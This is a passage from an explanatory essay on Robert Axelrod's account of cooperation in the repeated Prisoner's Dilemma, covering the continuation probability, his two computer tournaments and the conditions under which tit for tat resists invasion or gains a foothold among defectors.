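# Axelrod's account of how cooperation evolves in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and what a random ending contributes

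## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and how its length is set

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the Rand Corporation around 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each deciding whether to confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

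In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) used the game to ask when self-interested players will cooperate with no authority over them. His answer was that they can cooperate if they are likely enough to meet again, because each can later reward or punish the other for what happens now. Cooperation therefore depends heavily on how the model ends the meetings, and in Axelrod's version the players never know that a round is their last.

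### One round

The payoffs below are those of the player choosing the row, in Axelrod's usual numbers.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

A player who defects earns 5 points if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, while a player who cooperates earns 3 and 0 in the same cases. Defection therefore *dominates* cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. But if both players follow this reasoning, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have earned if both had cooperated.

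Two inequalities define the game. The first, T > R > P > S, produces the dilemma just described. The second, 2R > T + S, matters when the players meet repeatedly, because it means they can't do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With Axelrod's numbers, each player averages 2.5 points a round from taking turns and 3 from steady cooperation. If T were 7, taking turns would average 3.5, and steady cooperation would no longer be the pair's best option.

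Many later models use a simpler version, the *donation game*, in which a cooperator gives up c points so that the other player receives a larger amount b, and a defector does nothing. This gives T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and both inequalities hold whenever b > c > 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, the four payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Switching from cooperation to defection always gains a player exactly c, whatever the other player does, a property that *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) lists as "equal gains from switching". Axelrod's payoffs don't have this property, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

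Each act of cooperation in the donation game adds b − c to the pair's combined payoff. A population's average payoff divided by b − c is therefore the fraction of moves that are cooperative, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports its results in this form. As c approaches b, this gain shrinks to zero, and cooperation becomes a transfer from one player to the other.

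### Strategies for many rounds

In the repeated game, a strategy specifies a move, or a probability of each move, for every history of play that could arise. One round has four possible outcomes, so a player who remembers only the previous round has 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign a definite move to each outcome. For a player who remembers two rounds, the number is 2¹⁶ = 65,536, by the general formula in Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs*.

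In Axelrod's account, players recognise each other and remember their past interactions, but they cannot make binding promises, see the other's move in advance, walk away or change the other's payoffs. They need not be intelligent, since a strategy may be a habit or an inherited reflex, and Axelrod counts bacteria among the possible players.

Four strategies recur in the study of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. ALLD always defects and ALLC always cooperates. Tit for tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. GRIM, which Axelrod calls "permanent retaliation", cooperates until the other player defects once, then always defects. To compare them, suppose the other player follows a fixed script and defects only in round 2 (C stands for cooperate, D for defect).

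| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other player's script | C | D | C | C | C | |
| ALLC | C | C | C | C | C | 12 |
| TFT | C | C | D | C | C | 14 |
| GRIM | C | C | D | D | D | 18 |
| ALLD | D | D | D | D | D | 21 |

TFT defects once in response to the defection and then cooperates again, while GRIM defects for the rest of the game. ALLD scores highest here only because the partner's moves are scripted and cannot change in response. Against TFT, ALLD would have scored 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, for a total of 9, compared with 15 for steady cooperation. Axelrod generalises this in his first formal proposition, which holds that no strategy is best against every partner if the future matters enough.

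### A random ending

Players who know that they will meet exactly ten times have no reason to cooperate in the tenth round. They then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and so on back to the first. This reasoning from the last round to the first is called backward induction. Axelrod's model has no known last round from which to start it. After each round, the same two players play another with probability w, the continuation probability. Otherwise the match ends.

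A match lasts exactly n rounds if it continues n − 1 times and then stops, so

$$\Pr(\text{exactly } n \text{ rounds}) = w^{\,n-1}(1-w).$$

Match lengths follow a geometric distribution. When w = 0.9, the value Axelrod often uses, 10 percent of matches end after one round, 9 percent after two, and 8.1 percent after three, with each further length a little rarer. Slightly more than half of all matches are over by the end of round 7, but about 12 percent go beyond 20 rounds and 4 percent beyond 30.

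The mean length comes from adding up the chances that each round takes place at all. The first round is certain, the second has probability w, the third w², and so on:

$$X = 1 + w + w^2 + w^3 + \dots$$

Multiplying the series by w gives the same series without its leading 1, so wX = X − 1 and X = 1/(1 − w). For w = 0.9, the mean length is 10 rounds.

After any round of such a match, whether the first or the fortieth, the chance of another is 0.9 and the expected number of rounds still to come is 9. In a match of exactly ten rounds, by contrast, nine remain after the first round and only one after the ninth. Because the random ending keeps the expected remaining length constant, a calculation of whether a player gains by defecting in round 1 also applies to any later round, provided the same behaviour is expected to follow.

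The probability w refers to the next meeting between the same two players. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, model a population in which two players are chosen at random for each interaction. They separate the probability that the population has another interaction from the probability that the same two players ever meet again. These probabilities can be very different. In a group of ten, there are 45 possible pairs, so if another interaction follows with probability 0.99 each time, a given pair will meet again with a probability of only about 0.69.

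### Adding up the payoffs

A payoff in round n counts only if the match gets that far, which happens with probability wⁿ⁻¹. Two players who cooperate throughout therefore expect R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w) each, or 30 points at w = 0.9. Two who always defect expect P/(1 − w) = 10. When ALLD meets TFT, it gets T once and P thereafter:

$$T + \frac{wP}{1-w} = 5 + \frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.1} = 14,$$

while the TFT player gets S + wP/(1 − w) = 9. The same method gives every pairing of the four strategies. Each entry is the expected total of the strategy on the left.

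| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT | against GRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| ALLD | 50 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| TFT | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| GRIM | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |

TFT and GRIM have identical rows because no strategy in this small set defects and then returns to cooperating, so GRIM's rule of never forgiving a defection makes no difference.

### Impatience gives the same sums

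If the game is certain to continue forever instead of ending at random, but each player values a point in the next round at only 0.9 of a point today, endless mutual cooperation is still worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + …, or 30 points. The weights are the same, but they now measure impatience instead of the chance that a round takes place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash had already noticed this in comments on a draft of Flood's report.

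Axelrod lets w cover both effects, and economists, who usually write it as δ, do likewise. If p is the chance that the match ends after a round and r is the interest rate per round, Szabó and Fáth give the combined factor as

$$\delta = \frac{1-p}{1+r}.$$

A 10 percent chance of ending after each round, with no interest, makes δ = 0.9. A 5.5 percent chance of ending, with 5 percent interest, gives the same value. A player who cares only about the expected total has no reason to behave differently in the two cases.

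Under the random ending, scores vary from match to match. Two TFT players each collect 3 points per round and average 30 points per match, but a tenth of such pairs stop at 3 points each and about one in eight pass 60. If the match never ends and the players discount later payoffs instead, each player's discounted total is exactly 30 every time. The variation under the random ending matters to anyone running matches on a computer or in a laboratory. For the second of his computer tournaments, Axelrod set w at 0.99654, which makes the median length 200 rounds and the mean about 289. He drew five lengths at random and used them for every pairing. The lengths were 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds, an average of only 151.

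Some models include neither a random ending nor impatience. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024), for example, assumes infinitely many rounds of equal weight and scores a strategy by its average payoff per round. This corresponds to letting w approach 1. Multiplying an expected total by 1 − w converts it to a per-round payoff, so ALLD's 14 points against TFT at w = 0.9 come to 1.4 a round. As w rises towards 1, this figure falls towards 1 because the 5 points from the first round carry less weight.

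### Equilibrium, invasion and selection

V(A|B) is the expected total payoff to a player using strategy A against one using B. Two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* when neither player can gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. In the repeated game, ALLD against ALLD is still a Nash equilibrium, because no strategy can earn more than P per round against a player who always defects.

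Evolutionary models put the question to a whole population. Suppose that everyone uses A and one mutant turns up using B. Almost everybody the mutant meets will be an A player, so Axelrod says that B *invades* A if V(B|A) > V(A|A), and he calls A *collectively stable* if no strategy can invade it:

$$V(A|A) \ge V(B|A) \quad \text{for every } B.$$

This is equivalent to A being in Nash equilibrium with itself. ALLC fails this test because a lone ALLD player among cooperators scores 50 points, while the cooperators score 30 with one another.

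John Maynard Smith and George Price had proposed a stricter standard in 1973, the *evolutionarily stable strategy* or ESS. It keeps the inequality above and adds that if V(B|A) = V(A|A), then V(A|B) must exceed V(B|B). So if a mutant does as well against residents as they do against each other, residents must do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

TFT does not meet the extra condition. When an ALLC mutant enters a population of TFT players, everyone cooperates, and all four relevant totals are 30. ALLC cannot invade in Axelrod's sense, but TFT has no advantage over it either, so TFT is not an ESS. Biologists call such a newcomer a *neutral mutant*. In his notes, Axelrod treats collective and evolutionary stability as equivalent for strategies that are never the first to defect, but this tie is a counterexample under the strict definition.

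Neither definition describes how a population changes over time. For that, the usual tool is the *replicator equation*. If xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, fᵢ that strategy's expected payoff against the current mix, and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

Strategies that earn more than the average spread and those that earn less decline, in proportion to the gap. In biology the payoffs stand for offspring; among people the same equation can describe how they copy successful strategies. A version for separate generations multiplies each strategy's share by fᵢ/f̄, its payoff divided by the average. If a population starts with 90 percent TFT and 10 percent ALLD at w = 0.9, a TFT player expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 9 = 27.9 points and an ALLD player 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 10 = 13.6, with an average of 26.47. After one generation,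 ALLD falls to about 5 percent. If only 2 percent start as TFT, a TFT player expects 9.42 points and an ALLD player 10.08, so TFT's share shrinks.

Under the equation, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, however well it would do, so a modeller who wants mutants has to add them separately. The equation also does not remove a neutral mutant. In a population of only TFT and ALLC players, everyone earns the average, so the two shares do not change.

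## Axelrod's tournaments and the simulated succession of strategies

No strategy is best against every partner, so anyone judging tit for tat (TFT) has to choose which partners to test it against. Axelrod begins his case by claiming that TFT does well with a wide variety of partners. He wanted opponents designed by people who understood the game, since most laboratory subjects were seeing it for the first time. Axelrod (1992) recalls in *Citation Classic Commentary* that reading about computer chess gave him the idea of asking experts to submit strategies as programs and playing them against one another.

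### The first tournament

Fourteen entries came from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, most of whom had published on game theory. Axelrod added RANDOM, a program that cooperates or defects with equal probability. Each program played all the others and a copy of itself for 200 rounds, a length the entrants knew in advance. Axelrod ran the schedule five times, for a total of 120,000 rounds, and ranked the programs by their average points per match. Two players who always cooperate score 600 points each in a match, and two who always defect score 200 each.

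In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) offered the results as a "primer" on playing the game well. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted TFT, the simplest entry, which came first with an average score of 504. The result did not completely surprise the entrants, because Axelrod had sent them a report of a preliminary tournament in which TFT came second. Many of them had set out to improve on TFT.

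The top eight programs were all nice, meaning that they were never the first to defect. Their averages ranged from 472 to 504, while the best of the other programs averaged 401. Axelrod stretched the definition slightly to include programs that defected first only at the very end. The second-placed entry, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, scored 596 against its own copy, which is consistent with 198 rounds of cooperation and two of mutual defection. Defecting in the last two rounds against TFT gained it nothing, because 5 points and then 1 add up to the same as 3 and 3. Backward induction recommends defecting from the first round when the length is known, but its influence on the leading entries was limited to these defections at the end.

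Nice programs did well largely because they played one another. Each played eight of its fifteen matches against nice programs, counting its own copy, and scored about 600 points in each of those eight. Programs that defected first gave up most of those points. Johann Joss's entry, for example, played like TFT but defected 10 percent of the time after the other player had cooperated, and it averaged only 262 points a match against the eight nice programs.

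Axelrod prints one match between Joss's program and TFT round by round. Both cooperated until round 6, when Joss's program defected. TFT retaliated in round 7, Joss's program retaliated in round 8, and they continued to alternate defections. In round 25 Joss's program made another of its random defections while TFT was also defecting. Each then kept answering the other's defection with its own, so both earned 1 point a round until the match ended. The final score was 241 to 236. Axelrod calls this an echo effect. He thought many entrants had considered that the other player might punish a defection, but had overlooked that their own program would then retaliate against the punishment.

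### The two kingmakers

The eight nice programs scored almost the same against one another, so their order depended on how they scored against the other seven. James Graaskamp's entry, which came ninth, and Leslie Downing's, which came tenth, had the most effect on that order, and Axelrod called them kingmakers.

The figures below come from the full table of scores reprinted in Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* This Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol, and he had co-written the sixth-placed entry. The "other five" are the four lowest-placed entries and RANDOM.

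| Nice program, in final order | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing | Average against the other five | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 597 | 597 | 317 | 504 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 310 | 601 | 361 | 500 |
| Nydegger | 433 | 158 | 381 | 486 |
| Grofman | 376 | 309 | 353 | 482 |
| Shubik | 348 | 271 | 360 | 481 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 319 | 200 | 371 | 478 |
| Friedman | 307 | 207 | 360 | 473 |
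| Davis | 307 | 194 | 357 | 472 |

TFT had the lowest average of the eight against the other five, partly because it kept cooperating about half the time with RANDOM, which never responds to anything. TFT scored 441 against RANDOM, while Friedman's program, GRIM, scored 598 by defecting forever after RANDOM's first defection. Without the matches against the two kingmakers, TFT would have finished last of the eight.

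Downing's program judged how responsive its opponent was by continually updating two estimates: how often the other player cooperated after the program cooperated, and how often after it defected. It then made the choice that these estimates implied would give the best long-run score. Both estimates started at one half, which treated the opponent as unresponsive. Defecting scores better against an unresponsive opponent, so the program always defected in the first two rounds.

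The rest of each match depended on how the other program replied to these two defections. TFT's score of 597 fits a match in which it defected in reply in rounds 2 and 3, and both sides cooperated from round 4 onwards. By then Downing's program had evidence that cooperating led to good scores and defecting did not. Of the other seven nice programs, only Tideman and Chieruzzi's got a similar result. The other six responded in ways that led to long runs of defection.

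TFT was not the best possible strategy even for this field, as Axelrod pointed out himself. He found three programs that would have beaten its 504 points:

- Downing's own program would have averaged 542 if it had started by assuming that opponents were responsive.
- *Tit for two tats*, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have averaged 532. Axelrod had sent it to the entrants as a sample of how to write a program, and nobody submitted it.
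- LOOK AHEAD, the winner of the preliminary tournament, would have averaged 520.

He concluded that the experts had been too competitive and too slow to forgive. GRIM, the least forgiving of the nice entries, came seventh. (Axelrod's text calls it the lowest of the eight, but his table has Morton Davis's entry just below it.)

### The second tournament

Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported a second, larger tournament, whose entrants had all received his analysis of the first. It had 62 entries from six countries, plus RANDOM again. He had advertised in journals for small-computer users, and the entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. Anyone could have submitted TFT, but only Anatol Rapoport did, and it won again.

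This time the entrants did not know how long a match would last. The rules gave each round a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which Axelrod had chosen to make the median length 200 rounds. A match is still going after 200 rounds with probability w²⁰⁰, so he needed

$$w^{200} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad w = 0.5^{1/200} \approx 0.99654.$$

The mean, 289 rounds, is well above the median because a few matches would be extremely long, with one in 32 passing 1,000 rounds.

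Axelrod drew the five match lengths beforehand, so no match stopped at random during play. The 1980 article lists only four of them, as Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. They inferred the fifth, 156, from the stated average, and Axelrod's book confirms it. Five lengths drawn under the announced rule would average 151 rounds or fewer about one time in eight, so the sample was short but not extremely unusual.

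For the programs, this procedure was much like a random ending. The surviving code gives each one the round number, the running scores, each player's last move and a random number, but not the length of the match, so no program could time a defection for the last round. The entrants had also written their programs for a match that might stop at any point. The fixed lengths made the comparison fairer, since every pair played the same 755 rounds and no program gained from a lucky run of long matches.

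But the five match lengths, which ran from 63 to 308 rounds, covered only part of the range that the announced rule allows. Under that rule, about 19 percent of matches would end before round 63 and about 34 percent would go beyond round 308. The tournament therefore didn't test early defections that help only if the match stops almost at once, or plans for the four-hundredth round. Even under the announced rule, each round had a more than 99.6 percent chance of being followed by another. The tournament tested play in long matches without a known last round, so it gives little idea of how TFT would do where players may well not meet again.

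### Two lessons from the first round

Of the 62 entries, 39 were nice. Fourteen of the top fifteen were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen. The correlation between being nice and scoring well was 0.58. Cooperation was also more common than in the first tournament, and the average score rose from 2.10 points a round to 2.60.

Forgiving strategies were less successful in the second tournament. Tit for two tats, which would have won the first, came 24th when the biologist John Maynard Smith submitted it. Two submissions of the improved Downing program finished in the bottom half. Axelrod thought the entrants had drawn two different lessons from his report, with some deciding to be nice and forgiving and others deciding to take advantage of people who were.

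David Gladstein's TESTER was one of the programs designed to find strategies they could exploit. It defected in the first round. If the other player ever defected, TESTER cooperated once as an apology and played TFT from then on. Otherwise, it cooperated for two rounds and then defected in every other round. Because TESTER never defected twice in a row against tit for two tats, that strategy never retaliated, and it earned about 1.5 points a round while TESTER earned about 4. TFT retaliated in round 2, received the apology, and lost only one point compared with unbroken cooperation.

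Craig Feathers's TRANQUILIZER waited longer, usually cooperating for the first dozen or two dozen rounds before trying a defection. If the other player kept cooperating, it defected more often, but never in more than a quarter of the rounds while its average payoff was at least 2.25 points per round.

Neither program did well overall. TRANQUILIZER came 27th and TESTER 46th, because too many opponents retaliated. The two programs lowered the scores of forgiving programs without gaining enough themselves. TFT, which was nice but retaliated at once, did well in a field that contained both kinds.

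TFT won narrowly, averaging 434.73 points to 433.88 for Danny Champion's second-placed program. Unbroken cooperation would have given 453. Chance may have affected the top rankings, since some programs randomise their moves and TFT won only about 63 percent of the reruns by Knight and colleagues.

Axelrod checked instead whether the result depended on the mix of entries. He found that a program's scores against just five opponents predicted its overall average very well, accounting for 96 percent of the variance:

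$$\text{predicted score} = 120.0 + 0.202\,S_6 + 0.198\,S_{30} + 0.110\,S_{35} + 0.072\,S_{46} + 0.086\,S_{27}.$$

Here S₆ is the program's score against the entry that came sixth, and so on. Each of the five opponents stands for a group of similar programs. Axelrod asked what would have happened if each group in turn had been five times as large. In a sixth variant, he quintupled the part of the scores that the formula did not explain.

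TFT would have won five of these six hypothetical tournaments. In the other, which enlarged the group around the 30th-placed entry, it would have come second to a program by Robert Leyland that finished 49th in the real tournament. Leyland's program began by cooperating and then tested how much it could get away with, which worked unusually well against the 30th-placed entry.

This is good evidence that TFT's win did not depend on the exact proportions of the submitted programs. It is much weaker evidence about how TFT would do in a tournament that included programs nobody had thought of, since all six variants reuse the same scores.

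### Simulating later generations

A strategy may also owe its success to weak opponents that would soon disappear. To test this, Axelrod imagined a long series of tournaments in which successful programs became more common and unsuccessful ones rarer. He had already recorded how every program scored against every other, so he could calculate each generation without running new matches.

1. Start with equal shares for all 63 programs, about 1.6 percent each.
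2. Work out each program's average score against the current population, giving more weight to its results against common programs.
3. Multiply the program's share by that average score.
4. Rescale all the shares so that they add up to 1, and repeat.

These steps apply the discrete-generation version of the replicator equation. Axelrod suggested that the same kind of process could occur among people if players imitate others, keep what works for them, or lose their positions when they do badly.

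The percentages below give each strategy's share of an example population that starts out equally divided among three strategies. They are calculated from the payoffs already worked out for w = 0.9.

| Generation | ALLC | ALLD | TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 41.3 | 38.7 |
| 8 | 14.0 | 31.0 | 55.0 |
| 12 | 13.5 | 11.2 | 75.3 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 0.4 | 85.8 |

At first ALLD earns the most, 24.7 points against 23 for TFT, because a third of its opponents are unconditional cooperators. Its success makes those cooperators rarer, and by generation 4 they make up only a fifth of the population. ALLD then earns 19.5 points, while TFT earns 21.3. From then on ALLD declines, and some of the cooperators outlast it.

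Axelrod's 63 programs followed the same pattern more slowly. By the fifth generation, the eleven lowest-ranked entries had fallen to half their original share. By the fiftieth, the bottom third had almost disappeared, most of the middle third had begun to shrink, and the top third was still growing.

The clearest case of a rise and fall was Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice. It was a variant of TFT that defected in round 37 and then more and more often, unless the other player retaliated immediately. Its share grew for about 200 generations, along with those of the leading nice programs. But it depended on weak opponents that did not punish its defections, and as they died out its share shrank, until it was extinct by generation 1,000.

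TFT had the largest share throughout, and after 1,000 generations it was still growing faster than any other program. Axelrod took this as a sign that it did well against other successful programs, not only poor ones.

Axelrod called the simulation ecological, as opposed to evolutionary, because no new strategies ever appeared. A program that could have exploited the survivors of generation 1,000 could take part only if somebody had submitted it at the start. The speed of the changes also depends on the payoff values. Adding 10 points to each of the four payoffs would preserve the dilemma, but the programs' scores would be closer in proportion, so the losers would take longer to disappear.

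### Why tit for tat did well

Axelrod attributed TFT's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Niceness kept it out of unnecessary conflict. Quick retaliation discouraged programs such as TESTER from continuing to defect. TFT forgave after defecting once in return, so cooperation could start again. Its clarity made it easy for an opponent to see what TFT was doing and that the best reply was to cooperate.

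The tournaments support some of these four explanations more strongly than others. In both tournaments, niceness separated the high-scoring strategies from the low-scoring ones. Axelrod says that the best level of forgiveness depends on the environment, and the results of tit for two tats show that it changed with the strategies entered.

Clarity is harder to assess because nobody measured it. Short programs did no better than long ones on average in either tournament. Axelrod suggests that TFT benefited from being famous, since entrants expected to meet it and wrote programs that would cooperate with it. If so, part of its score came from its reputation, which an equally simple but unfamiliar strategy would have lacked.

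Axelrod also advised players not to be envious. When he had students play several dozen rounds in class, he told them to collect as many points as they could and to ignore the other player's total. They compared scores anyway. Sooner or later one defected to get ahead, the other defected to avoid falling behind, and both ended up with less.

TFT never gets ahead of its opponent, because each of its defections copies one that the opponent made a round earlier, so it can never have defected more often. If the opponent defects in the last round, TFT cannot reply and finishes exactly T − S = 5 points behind, as it did against Joss's program. Otherwise the scores are level. TFT still won both tournaments, while Joss's program finished twelfth despite averaging more than its opponent in 12 of its 14 pairings with other programs.

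## How likely another meeting must be for reciprocity to start and last

TFT's two tournament wins depended on which programs people submitted. In *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists*, Axelrod (1981) instead proved results that hold against every possible strategy. He worked out how likely two players must be to meet again for a population of TFT players to resist any newcomer, and how TFT could spread among players who always defect.

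Other researchers had already solved parts of the problem. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that natural selection can favour *reciprocal altruism*, in which an animal helps an unrelated animal that is likely enough to return the help. The economist Martin Shubik had studied discounted repeated games, in which later payoffs count for less, and Axelrod cites him for this way of adding up the payoffs in a match. The political scientist Michael Taylor analysed the discounted repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), but only for a limited set of strategies.

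### When tit for tat resists every other strategy

TFT is collectively stable if and only if

$$w \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} \quad\text{and}\quad w \ge \frac{T-R}{R-S}.$$

The first bound keeps out ALLD, and the second keeps out a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection. Surprisingly, the theorem requires checking only these two challengers, although there are infinitely many.

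TFT responds only to the challenger's previous move, so all that matters about the past in any round is whether TFT is about to cooperate or defect. Each time one of these two situations returns, the challenger's prospects are the same as before, because the chance of a further round is always w. A choice that was best the first time is therefore still best the next time. The challenger can do as well as possible by making one fixed choice for each situation, which leaves four possible plans.

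| When TFT is about to cooperate | When TFT is about to defect | Moves that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | C C C C … |
| Cooperate | Defect | C C C C … |
| Defect | Cooperate | D C D C … |
| Defect | Defect | D D D D … |

Players following the first two plans never defect, so they earn what TFT players earn with each other. The other two plans are alternation and ALLD, and if neither can invade TFT, no strategy can.

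Using the expected totals already worked out for ALLD against TFT and for two TFT players, ALLD fails to invade when

$$T + \frac{wP}{1-w} \le \frac{R}{1-w}.$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives T − wT + wP ≤ R, which rearranges to the first bound, T − R ≤ w(T − P).

An alternating player gets T, S, T, S and so on, for an expected total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Alternation fails to invade when

$$\frac{T+wS}{1-w^2} \le \frac{R}{1-w}.$$

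Since 1 − w² = (1 − w)(1 + w), this simplifies to T + wS ≤ R + wR, or T − R ≤ w(R − S), the second bound. The alternating player gains 2 points from each defection and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. The gain exceeds the expected loss of 3w when w is below 2/3.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the bounds are 1/2 and 2/3. The table gives a newcomer's expected total against TFT.

| w | Mean number of rounds | Always cooperating | Alternating | ALLD |
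|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 5.21 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6.67 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.81 | 6.5 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 26.3 | 14 |

A mean of three rounds (w = 2/3) is enough for TFT to resist every challenger. This is a low requirement, since a third of such matches end after one round and more than half end by the second. Below 2/3, alternating defection with cooperation against TFT pays better than always cooperating. Below 1/2, ALLD also pays better than cooperating, but alternation still pays more than ALLD until w falls to 1/4.

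The two inequalities that define the game guarantee that some value of w below 1 satisfies both bounds. The first bound is less than 1 because R > P, and the second because 2R > T + S. But the required value can be very high. If the temptation were 5.9 points instead of 5, the second bound would rise to 2.9/3, or about 0.967, and the game would have to last 30 rounds on average.

In the donation game, both bounds reduce to the same fraction:

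$$w \ge \frac{c}{b}.$$

Defecting once against tit for tat (TFT) saves the cost c of cooperating now but loses the benefit b in the next round, which takes place with probability w. Cooperating therefore does at least as well as defecting when wb is at least c. If b = 3 and c = 1, the game must last at least 1.5 rounds on average, but if the benefit is 10 percent larger than the cost, it must last at least 11.

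### Other strategies that can resist invasion

A high enough w is necessary for any cooperative strategy, not only for TFT. Against a strategy that cooperates in round 1, ALLD is sure of at least T + wP/(1 − w), while users of that strategy can earn no more than R/(1 − w) with each other. So no strategy that opens with cooperation can be collectively stable below the first bound, which is 1/2 with Axelrod's payoffs. (GRIM needs only this first bound, because a player who has defected against it once gains nothing by cooperating again.)

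Axelrod also shows that a nice strategy can resist invasion only if it responds, with some probability and at some later time, to the other player's first defection. Otherwise, a newcomer could invade by defecting once and cooperating in all other rounds. Tit for two tats and ALLC both fail this requirement.

However, the retaliation need not come quickly. Axelrod's most general theorem gives the exact condition for collective stability in terms of the points the other player has already collected. If the strategy cooperates now, the other player could defect in this round and every later one, earning T now and P in each later round. The strategy must defect now if those payoffs, added to the points already collected, would give the other player a higher expected total than residents earn with each other. Otherwise it may cooperate or defect.

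At w = 0.9, a nice strategy could let itself be exploited for six rounds in a row and still meet this condition. If it defects from round 7 onwards, an opponent who always defects would expect a total of 28.7 points, less than the 30 that cooperators earn. A seventh round of exploitation, followed by mutual defection, would raise the opponent's expected total to 30.9. Stability therefore does not require the quick retaliation that helped TFT against programs such as TESTER.

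### When the relationship is likely to end

A cooperative relationship can break down without any change in the payoffs if w falls below the thresholds. If w drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and stays there, a player facing TFT expects 7.5 points from continuing to cooperate and 7.81 from alternating between defection and cooperation. At 0.4, even ALLD scores higher than cooperation.

Axelrod gives examples of people who seem to stop cooperating with someone they are unlikely to deal with for much longer. Julius Caesar wrote that Pompey's allies stopped cooperating with him when they thought his prospects were hopeless. When a manufacturer is close to bankruptcy, even its best customers may refuse to pay, claiming that the goods were late or defective. A member of Congress who is likely to lose the next election may find it harder to do business with colleagues.

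In the last example, cooperation can also raise w. Axelrod notes that colleagues may help a struggling legislator get re-elected because they want to keep a reliable partner. His theorems, however, treat w as fixed and outside the players' control.

Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton apply the same reasoning to illness and old age in a chapter they wrote together. A sick or ageing partner is less likely to be there for the next interaction, so natural selection should favour defecting once a partner shows signs of decline. This could apply to microbes as well as animals. A microbe that lives harmlessly in its host has less to gain from restraint when the host is dying, and more to gain from multiplying quickly and infecting someone else. Their examples include gut bacteria that contribute to blood poisoning when the gut is wounded, and the yeast *Candida albicans*, which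 lives on healthy people but can invade the bodies of the sick and the elderly.

These examples fit the prediction but are not a strong test of it. A wound gives bacteria access to new tissue, and a weakened immune system lets yeast grow where the body would normally stop it. Both would happen even if the microbe always behaved the same way. Evidence for Axelrod and Hamilton's explanation would have to show that the microbe changes its behaviour in response to signs that the host may soon die.

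### How cooperation could start among defectors

A high probability of another meeting (w) does not by itself get cooperation started. Always defecting (ALLD) is in equilibrium with itself at any w, so it is always collectively stable. At w = 0.9, a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors can expect 9 points per match, while the defectors can expect 10 against one another.

Axelrod's solution is to let the newcomers arrive in a small group whose members meet each other more often than chance would predict. Let p be the share of a newcomer's matches that are with other newcomers. The newcomers are so rare that the defectors hardly ever meet one and still average P/(1 − w). TFT gains a foothold when

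$$p\,\frac{R}{1-w} + (1-p)\left(S+\frac{wP}{1-w}\right) > \frac{P}{1-w}.$$

At w = 0.9 the condition is 30p + 9(1 − p) > 10, or p > 1/21. If a TFT player is exploited once and then defects in 20 of every 21 matches, the 30 points from the other match are enough for it to break even with the defectors. At w = 2/3 the condition is 9p + 2(1 − p) > 3, or p > 1/7.

No strategy can invade ALLD with a smaller p than TFT needs. The strategies that can invade at this lowest p eventually cooperate before the other player does, never cooperate with ALLD a second time, and always cooperate with their own kind after that first cooperation. TFT does this from the first round. A strategy that did the same but first cooperated in round 10 would need the same p, because the delay reduces the possible loss and gain in the same proportion.

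Two of Axelrod's examples need qualifying. He says that when w is 0.99654, as in the second tournament, it is enough for TFT players to have one match in a thousand with each other, but his formula requires one in 579. He also says that more than a fifth is enough for cooperation to emerge when w is 1/2. That share would give TFT a foothold, but TFT is not collectively stable at this w, and players who alternate between defecting and cooperating could later invade.

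A foothold also differs from success in a population where everyone meets at random. If TFT players make up a share q of such a population, they meet each other with probability q, but defectors meet them just as often and collect T each time. TFT grows when

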